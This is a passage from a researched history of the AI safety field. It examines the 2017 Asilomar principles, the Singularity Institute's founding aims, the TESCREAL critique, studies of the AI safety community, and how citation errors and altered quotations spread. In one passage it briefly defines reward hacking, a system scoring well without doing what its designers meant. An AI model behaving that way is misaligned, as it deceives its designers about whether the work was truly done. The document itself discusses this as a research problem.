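A high threshold also favours vague wording, because specific commitments will usually lose some people's support. Andrew Maynard, who attended, and Jack Stilgoe saw this vagueness in the principles. Their *Guardian* article a few weeks later, *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI* (2017), called the principles "good stuff" but "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie".

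### Did AI researchers agree?

The institute said it aimed to find "the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist". Others soon left out the caveat that it might not exist. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, announced in January 2017 that "AI leaders and scholars" had developed and agreed the principles, and that more than 1,500 people had signed them. CSER's director was at the meeting and its researchers had helped draft the principles, so it wasn't a neutral observer.

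Many leading AI researchers attended, including Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell. So did economists, lawyers, philosophers, investors and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. The institute's account doesn't separate the researchers' answers from everybody else's, so we can't tell whether 90 per cent of the researchers supported each principle. And since the organisers chose whom to invite, even a unanimous vote would be weak evidence of what the thousands of researchers who weren't there believed.

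Bill Hibbard, who writes about AI safety and had attended the Puerto Rico meeting, was among those not invited in 2017. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, he says that he or either of two colleagues could have argued for a stronger principle on transparency if the institute had invited them. They might not have succeeded, but his complaint shows how the guest list could affect the text.

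The signatures are no better as a measure of opinion, because people who disagreed could choose not to sign, and not everyone who signed agreed with everything. Dan Weld, who had written the 1994 "call to arms" with Oren Etzioni, signed but had doubts about a principle called "Capability Caution". It says that, "there being no consensus", people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Weld agreed with the words, but he was bothered by the hint that superhuman AI might be coming very soon, which he thought would distract people from job losses and from terrorists using AI.

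Roman Yampolskiy, another signatory, drew a much stronger conclusion from the same principle, that safety researchers should assume AI will become "maximally capable". The two men had endorsed the same sentence while disagreeing about the danger. Gizmodo also made the principle sound stronger, describing it as a warning that "we should never underestimate the potential power of advanced AI". To its credit, the Future of Life Institute published Weld's objection itself.

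The claim that AI researchers agreed on the principles is accurate for many of the prominent researchers at one meeting, but unsupported for the field as a whole. The institute now calls the principles "widely-endorsed" on its page for the *Asilomar AI Principles*. That is fair given the number of signatures, as long as readers don't take "widely" to mean "by most researchers".

### Did the 2017 meeting copy the faults of 1975?

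Blue and Hogan argue that the institute borrowed Asilomar's prestige and repeated its worst practice, letting the people who build a technology decide how society should discuss it. They say the 2017 meeting shut out the public, strengthened the industry's hold on AI policy, and promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a leading moral priority.

Blue and Hogan's account of who was there is unreliable. They say more than 1,000 people attended, but the programme's lists contain 157, one of them unidentified. The lists omit at least two speakers, Demis Hassabis and Rao Kambhampati, but they can't be short by 800 people. Blue and Hogan may have confused participants with signatories.

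They also name six critics of the AI industry who were "conspicuously absent". Five of them aren't in the programme, but the sixth, Meredith Whittaker, is in the group photograph. Kate Crawford, whose later book they cite against the industry, spoke on a panel about law. They say human-rights organisations such as the Distributed AI Research Institute were missing too. That institute didn't exist until 2021, and the speakers in 2017 included Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union.

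Their description is also too simple. They write that the 2017 conference focused on existential risks and "doomsday speculations", but only one of its five main sessions was about superintelligence, and its principles cover privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The organisers of the 1975 meeting, by contrast, had kept weapons and social questions off the agenda.

These mistakes damage Blue and Hogan's case less than one might expect. The meeting was still by invitation, the organisers still wrote the first draft, and having a few critics on panels did not give the public a say. Some of their complaints about the text also hold up. For example, the principle on personal data gives people rights over data "they generate" but doesn't mention data that companies collect about them.

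Their best argument is that publicly funded scientists led the 1975 meeting, when recombinant DNA was hardly an industry, whereas the speakers in 2017 included senior people from Google, DeepMind, Facebook and OpenAI. Blue and Hogan describe a meeting in 2000 at which participants, including many of the original organisers, had already concluded that the old model no longer suited biology, partly because so many scientists had commercial interests. Berg, a veteran of 1975, wrote in 2008 that once company scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for this kind of agreement.

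Blue and Hogan say less about a more practical difference between the 1975 and 2017 meetings. In 1975 the participants ranked experiments by risk and said which needed an airlock and which had to wait. Within sixteen months the NIH had made similar rules a condition of its grants. The 2017 principles contain no such ranking, and nobody could lose a grant for ignoring them. The 2017 meeting would have done better to copy the 1975 one more closely on this point.

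## Checking participants' memories: who founded the field, and when

The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting taped the debate. No such recording exists of the founding of AI safety, and much of the story comes from people who took part. Most of them are alive and can answer questions, but memory is weak evidence for a founding moment because people remember what later turned out to matter and forget the plans that came to nothing. Some participants' reputations also depend on having been early.

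Even simple dates can be misreported. According to Edge's biographical note *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2001. LessWrong's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* has the same sentence word for word, so the two pages count as one source. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts the founding on 27 July 2000. Brian Atkins was signing emails as the institute's director by 3 September 2000, and the Wayback Machine saved a copy of its website on 14 September, so 2001 can't be right. The mistake may come from the institute's tax exemption, which let it accept donations from April 2001.

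The usual story also names Yudkowsky as the only founder, but Timelines lists him with two others who never became as famous, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins.

In a memoir posted online in 2026, a machine learning researcher implied that Stuart Russell started speaking out about AI risk after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The researcher had lived through those years but relied on a list of Russell's public appearances to correct this in the next instalment. The list included a conference panel in 2013.

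The best evidence therefore comes from documents of the time, such as mission statements, mailing lists, saved web pages and grant records, but these need checking too. The archived copy of Emerson (2004), *The SIAI Voice*, an institute newsletter, gives the web address intelligence.org, but the institute didn't move there until 2013. Somebody must have updated the addresses later, probably with a program. The change is harmless, but the archived text is not exactly what subscribers read in 2004.

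### Did the Singularity Institute set out to build AI or to make it safe?

According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a copy of an online encyclopedia article, the institute was founded "to accelerate the development of artificial intelligence" and has focused on risks only since 2005. If that is right, the organisation that many people treat as the start of AI safety began with nearly the opposite aim.

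The table shows what Yudkowsky and the institute wrote at the time. The mission statements come from the institute's tax returns, as Timelines quotes them.

| Date | Document | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | Launch of Yudkowsky's Singularitarian mailing list | Bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible" |
| January 2000 | Yudkowsky's plan for an institute | Build a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005 |
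| 2000 to 2006 | Official mission | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| About April 2001 | Announcement of tax-exempt status | "Directly implement the Singularity" |
| 2007 to 2009 | Official mission | Develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI, and foster a research community |
| 2010 to 2012 | Official mission | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and improve humanity's chances of survival |
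| 2013 to 2015 | Official mission | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has "a positive impact", and build one "as necessary" |

The first entry is from *LIST: Singularitarians*, which announced the mailing list. The second is from Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*, where "Singularity" means the creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. The plan laid out a work schedule for bringing about the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good had described. Yudkowsky wanted to write a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than people and repeatedly redesign itself.

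Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that a superhuman AI could prevent this if it arrived first. He also wanted his supporters to be ready to oppose attempts to regulate AI, or to evade the regulations if they passed. So he did want to accelerate AI, but in order to save humanity, much as Good had in 1965.

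Yudkowsky later marked much of the plan as obsolete, so it is risky to treat it as the institute's charter. But the changes he listed were to the method, and the goal stayed the same. A small private team would now write the program, instead of a whole industry built on free software. In September 2000, another member of the Extropians list asked whether the institute meant to do research on the coming Singularity or to "exercise a belief system". Atkins (2000), *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, preserves Yudkowsky's answer: "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence."

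The next month, Yudkowsky wrote that an organisation with a lifetime budget of $1 million would save six lives for every ten dollars if it brought the Singularity forward by four days. This assumes that the Singularity would prevent about 150,000 deaths a day. Another member, Samantha Atkins, objected that it was not at all clear whether the Singularity would save billions of lives or destroy them. In *Re: JOIN THE EXI! FUND THE REVOLUTION!* (2000), Brian Atkins replied that Yudkowsky meant "a friendly one", and complained that AI researchers were "doing clueless stuff" that was much more likely to end badly.

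Atkins's email shows that the founders were already using the word "Friendly" in October 2000. The tax return alone could not show this, because an organisation files its return after the year it covers, and the founders could have added the word to their first mission in 2001. Foresight Institute's 2001 announcement, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, contains both aims: the Singularity Institute would build the first transhuman AI, and it was starting to "evangelize Friendly AI" to other projects. In June 2001 the Singularity Institute published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long study of how to design an AI with benevolent goals.

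The claim that the institute set out to accelerate AI is therefore accurate but incomplete, because its founders wanted a friendly AI as well as an early one. The claim that it turned to risks in 2005 is off by at least four years. Yudkowsky's idea of the problem did change, though. According to Timelines, he realised some time between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, so in 2000 he may have thought friendliness would be fairly easy to achieve.

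The institute also never switched cleanly from building AI to making it safe. Its official mission was to develop a general AI until 2009, and the possibility of building one was still in the mission in 2015. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), an outsider's account from June of that year, describes the mission as lowering the risks of AI, so someone who read only that would miss both facts.

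The institute's current website would not have settled any of this. In *Major site upgrade at singinst.org* (2002), Yudkowsky announced that he had replaced an early introduction to the Singularity because it was out of date. Organisations routinely make such updates, so their websites mostly record what their members think now.

### Five starting dates

People who date the field from 2000 are usually thinking of organised work on friendly superhuman AI. The other common dates are based on different definitions of the field.

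| Starting point | What the field would have to be | An awkward fact |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, 2000 | Organised work on making superhuman AI friendly | The institute planned to build the AI itself. |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 | Academic study of threats to humanity's future | AI was only one of its subjects. |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | A subject of wide public and academic debate | The debate had already begun. |
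| Puerto Rico meeting, 2015 | A cause with money and mainstream researchers behind it | Funding a field is different from starting it. |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | A branch of machine learning | Extinction was not its subject. |

A broader definition would make all five dates too late. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On that view, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni were doing AI safety research in 1994, and so is anyone who tests hiring software for racial bias. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that many people in the field don't talk about the field this way. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI safety and AI ethics back to older research on technology and on industrial accidents, but dates their formal beginnings to the mid-2010s.

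People who think of AI safety as part of the study of existential risk can reasonably credit Bostrom's institute with founding the field. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes its mission as studying humanity's "big-picture questions", including the worst dangers. The institute closed in April 2024, after 19 years.

The case for 2014 depends on how much *Superintelligence* changed. The book brought the subject to far more people, but it did not start the debate. The researcher who corrected the date for Russell still credits it with getting the conversation started, but also mentions a newspaper article on the subject by Stephen Hawking, Russell and others from a few months earlier. Timelines lists an even earlier sign of recognition, the December 2009 third edition of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, which mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky for the first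 time.

The Future of Life Institute held a meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015 for AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence. Afterwards it published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk gave $10 million for such research, and that summer the institute chose 37 projects to fund. Toby Ord, who attended the meeting and worked at Bostrom's institute, described it as a watershed. The grants are better evidence than his judgment because they don't depend on anyone's memory.

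But grants can't show that the meeting changed researchers' minds. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) examines six years of campaigning by people in AI and attributes their successes to a shared culture and a shortage of AI talent that gave them bargaining power. One meeting could not have produced either the culture or the shortage.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere, turned the philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. *Concrete Problems* set out five problems: avoiding unwanted side effects, preventing reward hacking (in which a system scores well without doing what its designers meant), supervising systems when human feedback is scarce, exploring safely, and coping with situations unlike those in training. Researchers could run experiments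 on all five without believing that AI might wipe out humanity.

That gave the paper its wide appeal, but it is also a problem for this account of its role. *Mind the Gap!* describes the philosophers' concern as existential risk. Four years after the paper appeared, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) opened with the remark that no technical research agenda known to its authors explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. The explicit focus on existential risk had evidently been lost when the philosophers' concern became a research agenda.

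According to the 2026 memoir's rosier account of the same years, worries about extinction were "breaking into mainstream machine learning" by 2016. Both accounts may be right. The memoir also describes researchers at conferences listening politely and then changing the subject, which would explain why so little of the worry reached the published agendas. But a historian who had only the memoir would probably date the field's acceptance too early. As late as 2021, *AI Development for the Public Interest* called AI safety "still a nascent research community", with workshops at the big AI conferences but no conference of its own.

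### Who coined the words?

*Eliezer Yudkowsky*, another encyclopedia copy, credits Yudkowsky with coining "friendly artificial intelligence". The earliest dated use mentioned above is in Atkins's email of October 2000. Atkins was explaining what Yudkowsky meant, and he wrote as though the other members already knew the phrase, so the claim for Yudkowsky is plausible even though the oldest document is by Atkins. The email shows only that the term was in use within three months of the institute's founding.

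The origin of the term "alignment" is harder to trace. None of the institute's official missions between 2000 and 2015 contains the word. By late 2014 Russell was calling for AI that was provably aligned with human values, and the institute soon published a research agenda on "aligning" superintelligence with human interests. The vocabulary seems to have changed at about that time. But economists had long written about aligning people's incentives. Applying the word to machines was a small step that several people may have taken separately, and any claim that one person coined the term is unsupported.

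The paperclip example is the best-known story in AI safety. An AI with the harmless goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. In the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, the hosts of the philosophy podcast Overthink credit the example to Bostrom just after describing *Superintelligence* (2014). A listener would probably date it to that book, but Bostrom had used it in a 2003 paper, and it may be older than that. He and Yudkowsky knew each other's work and wrote for the same mailing lists, so searching those archives for paperclips before 2003 would test whether Bostrom came up with it. The underlying idea is older still if Marvin Minsky really did describe a machine that consumes the Earth's resources to solve the Riemann hypothesis.

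### The critics' history

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres published a rival history in April 2024. They argue that seven overlapping ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything people can. They call these ideologies TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance people with technology, and extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon. Rationalists are a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think clearly, and effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good.

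Sources disagree about who coined even a recent word like "TESCREAL". DAIR's *TESCREAL* page credits Gebru and Torres jointly, while *The Great Idolatry*, a blog post, credits Gebru alone. In an interview for Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres said "I came up with the acronym". Torres may have arranged the letters while the two of them worked out the idea, in which case DAIR's account and Torres's are both true.

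Torres argues in the interview that the profit motive explains why Google and Microsoft invested in AI companies but not why anyone founded them. The founders of DeepMind, Torres says, already believed that superintelligence would be the most important event in history and would bring either utopia or extinction. In Torres's account, the people racing to build AGI and the people warning against it come from the same movement, and AI safety "emerged directly out of" it.

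For one organisation, the Singularity Institute, early records document the overlap between these movements. Yudkowsky posted his plan to the Singularitarian, Extropian and transhumanist mailing lists. The institute sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's conferences in 2004 and 2005. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, which the institute used for recruiting. A later effective altruism conference adopted some features of the institute's annual summit and took on one of its organisers. Ben Goertzel, who published a cosmist manifesto in 2010, had been the institute's director of research.

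Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the concept is useful. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding all of them, when many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. This objection is strong when the label is applied to people in AI safety today, but weaker when it is applied to the small circle of 2000. Globaia, a sympathetic summary of the paper, includes the same warning that not everyone associated with the ideologies believes all of them.

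Brennan also accuses Torres of misrepresenting the philosophers in these circles. The philosophers discuss whether a tiny reduction in extinction risk could justify killing people, and Torres presents such arguments as signs of what the movement might do. Brennan replies that the philosophers mostly treat these conclusions as paradoxes to escape from. But Brennan does something similar with Torres's views. Torres once wrote that people need "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and Brennan answers at length as though Torres had asked only for the halt, listing the premature babies and disabled people who would die. Brennan allows that Torres may have overstated the point.

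DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* also traces the values behind AGI further back, to the eugenics movement. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism". Globaia dates the word to 1957 but says Huxley developed the idea while he was president of the Eugenics Society, a post he held from 1959 to 1962. These dates conflict, but the link holds because Huxley had already been active in the society for decades.

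A documented link to eugenics is a good reason to check whether someone's proposals still contain eugenic ideas, but it can't show that a warning about AI is false. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on an effective altruism forum, traces the critics' own rhetoric to twentieth-century arguments about Christian theology, but that can't show that the critics are wrong either.

Torres makes the strongest claim, telling Hendrix that AGI would almost certainly not be a topic today if these ideologies had never existed. This claim is unsupported. In 1955 the Dartmouth organisers proposed to simulate every feature of intelligence, and in 1958 Good described machines designing better machines, three decades before the transhumanist movement took shape. Torres could more easily defend the claim that the movement influenced who founded today's AI companies and what those founders hoped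 for.

### How Ahmed and her colleagues studied the community

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA, and four colleagues studied how people in AI safety recruit one another and produce knowledge, rather than where their ideas came from. They began in 2022 by looking at whom the FTX Future Fund supported. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was then giving large sums to the field through the fund.

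Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what is true. Its members had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so its influence could outlast any single funder. The community continued after the Future Fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's business in 2022.

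Ahmed has added some detail in interviews. Many members had studied computing, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and they had read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*. Much of their research appeared on forums without peer review, and people built on it very quickly. But some professors who took Future Fund money considered it an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it.

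Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* supports the main finding, describing how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. But the study starts with the people Bankman-Fried paid, and because he was an effective altruist, it will find many effective altruists. The study is good evidence about that network, but weaker evidence about how much of AI safety lies outside it.

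The peer review was unusual too. The study appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's paper, and one of the editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. Reviewers elsewhere had complained that some of the papers generalised too much about people. The editors thought those reviewers were protecting the powerful. They may be right, but critics who review one another show some of the insularity that Ahmed and her colleagues describe.

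The dates Ahmed and her co-authors give also need care. They write that since the early 2000s a community has attracted people interested in effective altruism and longtermism, but nobody used either name until the 2010s. Luke Muehlhauser makes the same mistake in his timeline, which puts modern labels on old stories. When Ahmed told Overthink that people had studied bias in AI for many years before a community called itself AI safety, she was counting from when the field got its name. Its members were active at least ten years earlier, by her paper's account.

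## How errors spread from one account to the next

LessWrong and Edge give the same wrong founding year for the Singularity Institute in the same words, so at least one of them copied. Honest writers can pass on an error like this by copying a reference without reading the source, shortening a quotation, running two passages together or dropping a "might". Each new copy makes the error look better supported.

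### Copying a reference unread

Misprints reveal how often scientists copy references from one another. If dozens of papers have the same wrong page number, most of their authors probably copied it from an earlier reference list.

Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, used this idea to estimate what share of scientists read the papers they cite. They looked at about 4,300 citations of a famous 1973 physics paper and found 196 with misprints. There were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. So 151 of the 196 repeated somebody else's mistake. If the other 45 came from people who had read the paper, the share of readers was 45/196, or 23 per cent.

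That estimate is too high, because someone who copies a reference can also add a new misprint. Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model in which each new author finds the paper in an earlier reference list, then either looks up the original or copies the reference, and sometimes makes a new misprint in either case. If *N* is the number of citations, *T* the number with misprints and *D* the number of different misprints, the share of readers in the model is (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*), or 22 per cent. Allowing for the first citation, which was presumably right, lowers this to 17 per cent. Their headline figure is "about 20%".

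In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) extended the method to twelve physics papers and got estimates from 11 to 58 per cent. They also answered some objections. Some authors repeat their own misprints rather than copy someone else's, but allowing for this raises the simple estimate only from 23 to 29 per cent. Some misprints are easier to make than others, but even one with a 1 in 50 chance would appear about four times among 196 misprints, not 78 times. The citation database also adds mistakes, which accounted for 16 of the 88 misprints they checked.

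A more serious objection is that a scientist may read a paper carefully and later copy the reference from someone else's list to save time. Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they cannot rigorously rule this out. But they also count as a "reader" anyone who took the reference from the paper or a reliable database, even someone who never got past the title. The 20 per cent is best treated as a rough estimate of what share of authors took the reference from a trustworthy source.

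Distorted wording can spread in the same way. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe an earlier study of a passage by the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset that two sociologists had quoted with three distortions. Of the seven later papers that cited the sociologists and quoted the passage, six repeated all three distortions. Seven papers is a very small sample, but the result is hard to explain without copying.

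Misprints also misled Simkin and Roychowdhury, who counted more than 24,000 papers in a set of physics data in an earlier report. Of these, 5,735 turned out to be misprinted references to other papers.

### How long an error survives

Suppose an error passes along a chain of writers, each copying the one before. If each writer has a 20% chance of checking the original, and those who check always correct the error, then the error has an 80% chance of surviving one copying and about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of surviving five.

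This calculation assumes that the writers decide independently whether to check, that each uses only one earlier account, that those who don't check copy exactly, and that nobody adds a new error. It also assumes, optimistically, that checking always catches the error. Someone who looks up Good's chapter to confirm the page number may not notice that half a sentence is missing from the quotation. If checkers notice the error only half the time, it survives five copyings with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The figure of 0.2 comes from physicists looking up references, which is easier than comparing texts word for word.

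Real accounts are also copied by more than one person. If two people copy each account, the fifth round contains 32 accounts, and on average between 10 and 11 of them still have the error. The share of accounts with the error has fallen to about a third, but somebody who searches for the claim will now find about ten sources that agree on it, where there was originally one.

### How often citations misrepresent their sources

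The best measurements of citation errors come from medicine. Medical researchers call any claim with a source attached a "quotation", even without quotation marks, and count an error when the source doesn't support the claim. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations. They estimate that 16.9 per cent were wrong in some way and 8.0 per cent were seriously wrong, which usually means that the source did not support the claim at all. A typical minor error was to write "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

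Ten years earlier, Jergas and Baethge had put the total error rate at 25.4 per cent in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015). The new figure is lower because of a change in the counting. Some studies reported only the number of references, which makes the error rate too high because authors often cite the same reference several times. For the new review, Baethge and Jergas estimated the missing numbers of quotations. When they did the same for the 28 older studies, the old figure fell to 17.0 per cent. They found no sign that accuracy had improved since research on the subject began in the 1980s.

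The error rate also varies widely around the average. On their figures, a new study of the same kind could plausibly find a rate from 5 to 46 per cent. Rates outside medicine seem to be roughly similar. *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, reports a study of 306 citations in ecology. The source did not support the claim in 7.2 per cent of them, and another 11.1 per cent were ambiguous.

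These percentages are a poor guide to the history of AI. Most of the medical studies checked research articles in peer-reviewed journals. They rarely covered reviews or editorials, and Baethge and Jergas excluded studies of the web. The usual story about AI safety appears mainly in popular books, forum posts and the opening paragraphs of technical papers. A technical paper's results don't depend on the history in its introduction, so neither the author nor the reviewers have much reason to check a detail such as the date of Good's chapter.

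Readers can correct a forum post in public, as Wei Dai did with Muehlhauser's date for the Extropians' archive, whereas an error in a book usually lasts until the next edition, if there is one. But people who copy a post may not read the comments, and so may repeat an error that was corrected there.

### Good's "last invention"

Good's best-known sentence is a useful test because so many people have quoted it. Good calls his machine "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it is docile enough to explain how people can control it. Barrat complains that two things in Good's chapter are "almost always" left out, this condition and the opening line about human survival.

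The table compares eleven later texts. Earlier sections covered Vinge, Barrat, Graphcore and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, whose passage on Good appears among the extracts on Bookmate, a reading service. *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* is the neuroscientist Christof Koch's 2015 review of Bostrom's book in Scientific American. *The human era is ending*, the philosopher John Gray's 2023 review of Barrat's book in the *New Statesman*, opens with a long quotation from Good. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* is a blog post about Good's chapter.

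The other four are web compilations, useful here only as examples: a course page from Roanoke College; a page of quotations from Good on the online library Organism Earth; Orion's Arm's *Good, Jack*, from the encyclopedia of a science fiction universe; and You On AI's *I. J. Good*, from an online guide to AI.

| Text | The proviso | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Kept | Adds a sentence from Good's conclusions after some dots |
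| Barrat, 2013 | Cut with dots, then restored | Drops Good's references |
| Bostrom, 2014, on Bookmate | Kept | Drops Good's references |
| Scientific American, 2015 | Kept | Replaces Good's references with dots |
| Graphcore, 2016 | Kept | Adds a hyphen to "ultraintelligent" |
| Roanoke College, 2017 | Cut with dots | Names Barrat's book as the source |
| Gray, 2023 | Cut without a mark | Drops "Thus"; has "super-intelligent" in the opening line |
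| flyingpenguin, undated | Kept | Keeps Good's references |
| Organism Earth's page on Good, undated | Cut without a mark | Also quotes Good's conclusions |
| Orion's Arm, undated | Cut without a mark | Drops Good's references |
| You On AI, undated | Kept in paraphrase | Calls the condition "the unsolved part" |

Excluding the compilations, five of the seven texts keep the proviso, Barrat cuts it and then restores it, and only Gray leaves it out. This doesn't fit Barrat's claim that the proviso is "almost always" omitted. But Barrat wrote in 2013, and of the dated texts only Vinge's essay is older. The sample also isn't random, and people who write at length about the dangers of AI have a good reason to keep the proviso. Barrat's claim is therefore unsupported for the years before his book and probably false for serious writing since then. A few lines later he says "frequently omitted",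 which is easier to defend. Three of the four compilations cut the proviso, so his complaint may be fair about lists of quotations, where people prefer short excerpts.

Barrat complains in his book that people leave out the proviso, but he may have helped to spread the omission. He first prints the passage with an ellipsis in place of the proviso, to show how people usually quote it, and gives the full sentence two paragraphs later. Roanoke's page has the version with the ellipsis and credits it to the book, so its readers can't tell what was left out. Gray's review of the book has a full stop instead of the ellipsis, so his readers can't tell that Good's sentence continues.

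Gray writes that by 1998 Good had "radically altered his stance", and quotes the note in which Good wanted to replace "survival" with "extinction". With the proviso cut, Good seems to have had no worries in 1965, so the change looks much greater than it was.

### Joining passages

Gray also explains Good's change of mind by saying that the machines would amend their own programming and weaken or outwit any rules that protected people. But in the note Gray quotes, the only reason Good gives is competition between countries. Gray has probably mixed Good's opinion with Barrat's, or with his own.

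Joining separate passages in a quotation can also make an author look more careful than he was. Vinge follows Good's "last invention" sentence with an ellipsis and then Good's forecast that somebody would probably build the machine in the twentieth century. The forecast comes from the chapter's conclusions, more than forty pages later, where there is no proviso. Putting the two passages together makes the proviso seem to cover both. Another printing of the essay, *The coming technological singularity*, puts the ellipsis on its own line, which makes the gap easier to see. Neither printing shows that Vinge cut the end of Good's second sentence.

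Some retellings attribute words to the wrong person. One reader's published notes on Bostrom's book reproduce Good's whole passage, including its proviso, under Bostrom's name and a section heading, without mentioning Good. Someone who relied on the notes would quote Good's words as Bostrom's and date them about fifty years too late.

Other errors attach a later fact to an earlier event. *I. J. Good*, a page on Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions, describes Good as a statistician at Virginia Polytechnic Institute when he made his forecast in 1965. But the title page of Good's chapter places him at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, and Barrat says he moved to Virginia in 1967. Virginia Polytechnic's catalogue entry for its 2005 reissue of Good's work lists its statistics department beside his name, so the mistake could easily have come from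 there.

### Losing a "might"

In the extract on Bookmate, Bostrom wrote cautiously that Good "might have been the first" to state the essentials of an intelligence explosion. But Koch, reviewing Bostrom's book for Scientific American, wrote that the idea "was first pointed out by" Good in 1965. A year after Koch's review, Graphcore said that Good "originated" it. Good's lecture of December 1958 shows that the 1965 date is too late.

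Koch seems to have been careful with the quotation itself. In Good's chapter, references to his earlier work follow the words "left far behind". Bostrom's version omits them without an ellipsis, but Koch's has one in the right place. He can't have got it from Bostrom's version, so he or an editor probably looked at the chapter. Yet in the sentence introducing the quotation, he still turned Bostrom's guess into a fact.

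The missing references matter because one of them is to the IBM report that contains the 1958 lecture. Vinge, Barrat, Bostrom, Graphcore and Gray all omit the references without marking the omission, so their readers see what looks like a complete argument dated 1965, with nothing to suggest that Good had made it before. The flyingpenguin post keeps the references, and its title dates the chapter to 1964, when Good finished revising it.

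You On AI makes the bolder claim that researchers at "every major AI lab" cite Good's paper in their founding documents. It gives no source, and a single major lab whose founding documents don't mention Good would refute it. The same page describes the proviso correctly, but that doesn't guarantee that its historical claims are accurate.

### When repetition looks like confirmation

Steven Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard, mapped how a field came to believe a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. Many researchers thought that patients' muscle fibres produced β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damaged the fibres. For *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Greenberg collected every English-language paper on the PubMed database that discussed the claim. He found 242 papers and recorded 675 citations between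 them, noting whether each one supported the claim.

Of the ten papers that contained the most important evidence from patients, four supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supporting papers received 94 per cent of the citations to this evidence. All four came from one laboratory, which had also produced two of the other six and hardly ever cited them. Nobody published a rebuttal of the unwelcome results, but people stopped mentioning them.

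Greenberg named several ways in which citations went wrong. In "amplification", authors cite reviews and other papers that contain no data on the question, which adds supporting citations without adding evidence. In "citation diversion", an author cites a paper for something it doesn't show. One study had found neither β amyloid nor the protein it comes from in three of five patients, and a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. In "transmutation", a hypothesis comes to be treated as fact merely because somebody cites it as one, which is roughly what happened to Bostrom's "might".

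He also counted the chains of citations that led from one paper to another. By 2007 there were 220,553 supporting chains and 28 critical ones, and 63 per cent of all the chains passed through a single review article. That percentage is more informative than the totals, because chains multiply very fast as a literature grows. One new paper that cites a popular review adds a chain for every chain the review already had, so there could be 220,553 supporting chains without anywhere near that many people being persuaded.

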